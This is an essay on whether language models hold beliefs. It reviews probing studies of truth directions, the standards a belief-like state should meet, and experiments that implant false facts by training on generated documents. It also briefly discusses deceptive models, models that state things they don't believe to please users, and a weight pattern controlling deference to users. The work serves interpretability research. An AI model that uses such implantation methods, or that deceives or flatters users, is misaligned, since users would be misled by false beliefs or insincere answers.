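Here h is the list of activations, μ is the average list for the training statements, and w contains one weight per activation. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts a score into a probability. Suppose each list had only two activations, with weights 2 and −1. A statement whose activations were 1.5 and 0.5 above average would score 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, which gives a 92 per cent probability of being true. One whose activations were 0.2 and 1.4 above average would score −1, which gives 27 per cent. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if statements further along it are more likely to be true.

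Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why examining a model's internal states might work better than studying its behaviour. Economists can get people to reveal their beliefs by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive money and may not want any. However, we have far better access to a model's inner workings than to anyone's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs, although Smolin and Wilder have since predicted the decisions of strong models well from a single inferred degree of belief.

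### Four standards and their hedges

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like.

| Standard | What it requires | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The statements that the state marks as true are mostly true | Only "reasonably" accurate, and only on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs |
| Coherence | The marks are logically consistent, and rewording a statement does not change its mark | Consistent "or near enough" |
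| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for different subjects | A matter of degree, and relative to the techniques available |
| Use | The model uses the state to work out its output | It "tends" to do so, "in a role appropriate for belief" |

They even say that a more coherent state is more belief-like "other things being equal".

These hedges can excuse some failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) scored probes by how often they ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When the prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B whether equations such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" were correct, a probe trained on similar equations scored only 0.59, which fails the accuracy standard. But a small model may not be able to do three operations before it starts to answer. If it can't, we should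 not expect it to have a true belief yet, and the hedge excuses the failure.

Uniformity can fail even when the information is present. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". It scored 0.57 on similar statements about lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations for the longer lists separated true statements from false ones, but along a different direction.

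Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that a successful probe shows only a correlation, because the model may ignore the information that the probe finds. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes sequences that depend on a hidden state, for which an ideal observer would revise the probability of each possible state as the sequence continued. A probe could read these probabilities accurately from the activations of OLMo 2 1B, another small model, but replacing the activations did not change the model's predictions as it should have. These probabilities are "beliefs" only in a technical sense, but a probe for beliefs about Paris could likewise find information that the model does not use.

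The best-known failure of coherence involves negation. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on non-negated statements such as "Penguins can fly" and obtained high accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently detected a property that merely correlated with truth in the original statements. Many properties do, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

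*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that the failure had more to do with the model than with the probe, and tested this on models ranging from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations of a statement, but less well to general question-answering benchmarks. Poulis and colleagues themselves found that in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements classified negated ones almost exactly backwards, but by the middle layers it classified both kinds well. Activations in the early layers mostly mix truth with whether the sentence contains "not", and the model separates the two later.

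Negation is therefore no longer a good reason to think that probes cannot find a coherent state. But an investigator now has to choose the right layer and watch the wording. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction in the early and middle layers almost perpendicular to the direction found without the question. The study's four models were all small, so larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

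Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. They applied linear probes to the residual stream (the list of numbers that each layer adds its output to) and to single attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens).

- **Accuracy:** large models distinguished strongly between true and false statements.
- **Use:** moving the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models did.
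- **Coherence:** results were moderate across models. The researchers measured this with calibrated probes and by testing probes on different datasets from those used to train them.
- **Uniformity:** probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects.

The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard theories, such as a minimal form of functionalism.

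Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on one narrow task, so their result on uniformity is compatible with the failure on lists of cities. "Moderate" coherence is harder to assess, because Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold and point out that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either.

The result on use is the most important because it comes from intervening on the model, but a change in behaviour is not enough, since altering activations might simply damage the model. Herrmann and Levinstein describe better evidence. If a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should switch to recommending a newspaper rather than produce nonsense. The right change also depends on the model's goals, because an honest model and a deceptive one could use the same true belief to produce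 opposite answers.

### Implanted facts

Researchers can also change a belief by further training and see what else changes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false statements. They chose statements that varied in plausibility:

- an event after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
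- a false but conceivable earlier event, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
- a subtle technical falsehood, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane;
- an egregious falsehood, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance would divide the force by eight and not by four.

They compared three methods. The first put a persuasive case for the falsehood in the model's instructions. The second edited selected weights and performed poorly on almost every test. The third trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the falsehood as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

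| Test | Falsehood in the instructions | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use it in related tasks and estimates? | Usually | Usually |
| Does the model keep it when challenged? | Often not | Usually |
| Does an ordinary truth probe classify it as true? | Usually | Usually |
| Can a specially trained probe tell it from a genuine truth? | Yes | Yes, except for the most plausible falsehoods |

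Egregious falsehoods did worse than the others on most of these tests.

Training counts as an intervention on a belief only if it does more than teach the model to repeat sentences. Slocum and colleagues therefore used tasks that look unlike the training documents. After training a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The evidence from code is more convincing, because the documents also described consequences of each falsehood and may have nearly answered some of the indirect questions.

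Several generalisations about belief held for most of the falsehoods after the intervention. The models affirmed the falsehood when asked, as the sincere-answer generalisation predicts, and relied on it in tasks, as the belief–desire generalisation predicts. They also drew inferences from it. The inverse cube law, for example, affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

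The gravity example also produced an exception. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. Someone could say that the model believed the law and the request to find mistakes interfered, or that it was in between believing and not believing. It is more useful to know that implanted beliefs are more fragile when they contradict basic knowledge of the world, because an investigator can then predict where the generalisations will weaken before the model answers.

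The challenges included telling the model that it had just learned something false, and having it debate Claude Sonnet 4 for four rounds. Models trained on documents usually kept their position and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Having Qwen3 32B reason for longer also made little difference. This persistence resembles knowledge, since someone who knows where Paris is won't give way to a clever debater. But believers should also respond to evidence, and the debater was right about the cakes, so the test is a better measure of how firmly a model holds a belief than of whether it has one.

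A model that drops a claim from its instructions when challenged may have believed it and then changed its mind. Slocum and colleagues conclude that such models never really believed the falsehoods. But the ordinary truth probe classified most of the falsehoods as true, and the special probe is weak evidence of disbelief because it partly relied on features associated with hypothetical scenarios and with how normal a text seems. Slocum and colleagues also accept that a model can represent a falsehood distinctively without disbelieving it.

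How deeply a model accepts its instructions can also depend on its training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained on documents about many facts. Each document began with its fact in a marked space, so that the model would learn to treat any new fact placed there like one learned in training. On some tests this worked nearly as well as training on each fact separately, but on others it did worse. The rate of belief kept rising as the number of training facts increased. So the generalisation that models do not really believe statements in their instructions holds at best for models trained in the usual way.

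### Representations and action

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have the kind of internal representations that beliefs require. They take five conditions from the main theories of representation. An internal representation should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

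The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the rules or the board. Probes of its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But a sufficiently powerful probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board from it. To rule this out, the researchers changed the activations that seemed to represent a square. The model then predicted moves that suited the altered board, so it was using the representation.

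As an example of structured representation, Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on Llama 2 in which a probe arranged activations for place names much as the places appear on a map. Their evidence for reasoning includes a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku combined separately stored facts to answer a question. The evidence for representations is strong, but representing something does not amount to having beliefs about it. Nearly every theory of belief also requires some connection with action, and Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that language models have this connection.

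Goldstein and Levinstein are not very worried that chatbots only produce text, since a person could live entirely through text and still have beliefs. Coding agents also carry out long plans and revise them when a test fails. However, these agents get their goals from users, and many start each session without any memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat, because a slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently. They suggest in reply that each session may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that all the sessions may share a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads the model to say things it does not believe.

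Attributing the answers to separate agents makes each belief less useful for prediction. The other reply is easier to test with a probe, because if a model says "Rome" only to please a user, its internal state should still favour Paris.

Estimates read from a model's internal states can differ from its stated answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of a forecasting model and two others, and obtained probabilities that were much better calibrated than the stated ones. One explanation is that the models had better estimates than they reported. Another is that a probe trained on how past events turned out may itself correct a model's overconfidence, as an editor might learn that a colleague's "certain" means about 80 per cent. In that case, the improved estimate could not be attributed to the model.

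### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a state could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being a belief. It could instead be an acceptance, which Michael Bratman distinguished from belief in 1992. Accepting a proposition means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, Ann may have no idea whether a dinner guest is allergic to nuts, but cook as if he were. If she were only choosing a birthday card for him, she would not take the allergy for granted. What she accepts changes with the practical stakes, although her evidence is the same. Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts.

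Like beliefs, accepted propositions affect what a system does, appear across many subjects and have to be fairly consistent with one another. A probe learns to match the labels "true" and "false", which do not separate what a model believes from what it accepts. Friedman and Duede think we can separate the two only by changing the evidence and the stakes and observing the model across many contexts. The theory that beliefs come in fragments raises the same difficulty for probes.

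Friedman and Duede use an example from neuroscience to show why behaviour should come first. Some fish produce weak electric fields and use them to find objects in the dark. Researchers first studied how the fish responded to electrical signals applied to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey causes much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

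Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of belief, though, because it depends on the stakes as well as the agent's confidence. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent confident that a traveller's passport is valid. Booking a ticket gains 1 point if the passport is valid and loses 9 if it is not, so booking is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points on average. If booking with an invalid passport instead loses 50 points, the average is 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55, and the agent should check the passport first, even though its confidence has not changed.

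A representationalist has a good reply to this because, as Goldstein and Levinstein stress, we have "perfect internal access" to language models and can find out much more about what their representations do. An investigator could raise the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, and take a probe reading each time. If the agent stopped booking but the reading stayed at 95 per cent, this would suggest a stable belief. If the reading fell, the agent may only have accepted that the passport was valid. But the representationalist would still have to study the model in different contexts. She would also have to assume that the probe works equally well when the stakes change, which is not safe if a short question can change the truth direction.

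Internal evidence can show how a model separates belief from reality, as well as whether a statement is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." The models answered "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. The same kind of internal state held the colour in both cases and did not mark it as belief or reality. A separate mechanism selected which colour to use. In three models, transferring the state from one case to the other moved the result 87 to 95 per cent of the way towards the result for the case it came from.

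A probe that read only the colour would miss the difference between Anna's belief and reality, but examining the selecting mechanism could reveal it. Perhaps a similar mechanism separates what a model believes from what it accepts. But Steele and colleagues knew what to look for because the models already gave different answers about Anna and the world. There is not yet such a clear behavioural contrast between belief and acceptance, which supports Friedman and Duede's view about where to start.

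### How much of the hedge remains

The best case for Fodor's hope concerns an interfering factor rather than a belief. According to *Belief Without Justification*, a single table of weights largely controls how far a model defers to its user in ten of eleven open models. Weakening one pattern in that table reduced deference by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening it increased deference by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. An investigator could then treat "unless the user is pressing it to agree" as a condition to measure, and partly switch off, before seeing the model's answer. If the model says "Rome" to an insistent user but "Paris" after the investigator weakens this pattern, she has independent evidence that pressure caused the wrong answer.

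In the eleventh model, Mistral 7B v0.3, deference was spread across the weights, so the method failed. The researchers had predicted this from the weights, so they understood something about the mechanism. But the failure also supports Schiffer's worry that different realisers of the same mental state may need different completers. A lower-level condition that works for ten models does not give us a law about all models, and deference is only one of many interferers.

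Internal evidence narrows the hedge. The implanted facts narrow it too, since we can now add "unless the belief contradicts basic knowledge of the world". But that condition is stated in terms of what else the model takes to be true, not in terms of weights and activations. This fits Davidson's claim that each exception we state brings in further mental terms.

Probes mostly replace one hedge with another. An investigator no longer has to assume that a model will affirm what it believes under favourable conditions, but she has to assume that a probe's output matches the belief if she has chosen the right layer, a suitable kind of statement and the same instructions as in the probe's training. The new conditions are better because she can specify them all beforehand and check them without interpreting the model's answer. But she also has to assume that the internal state the probe detects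 plays "a role appropriate for belief". To define that role, she needs the same hedged generalisations about belief, speech and action that she hoped to replace.

The falsehoods placed in a model's instructions show why an investigator cannot simply drop this last assumption. An ordinary probe classified them as true, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. Slocum and colleagues gave more weight to the model's behaviour, and to another probe that agreed with it. Davidson thought people would likewise give behaviour more weight than a brain scan. An investigator could remove the exceptions by treating the first probe's result as final, but "belief" would then mean only what that probe detects. She would still need to find out when such a state leads a model to say "Paris" or to book the right train.
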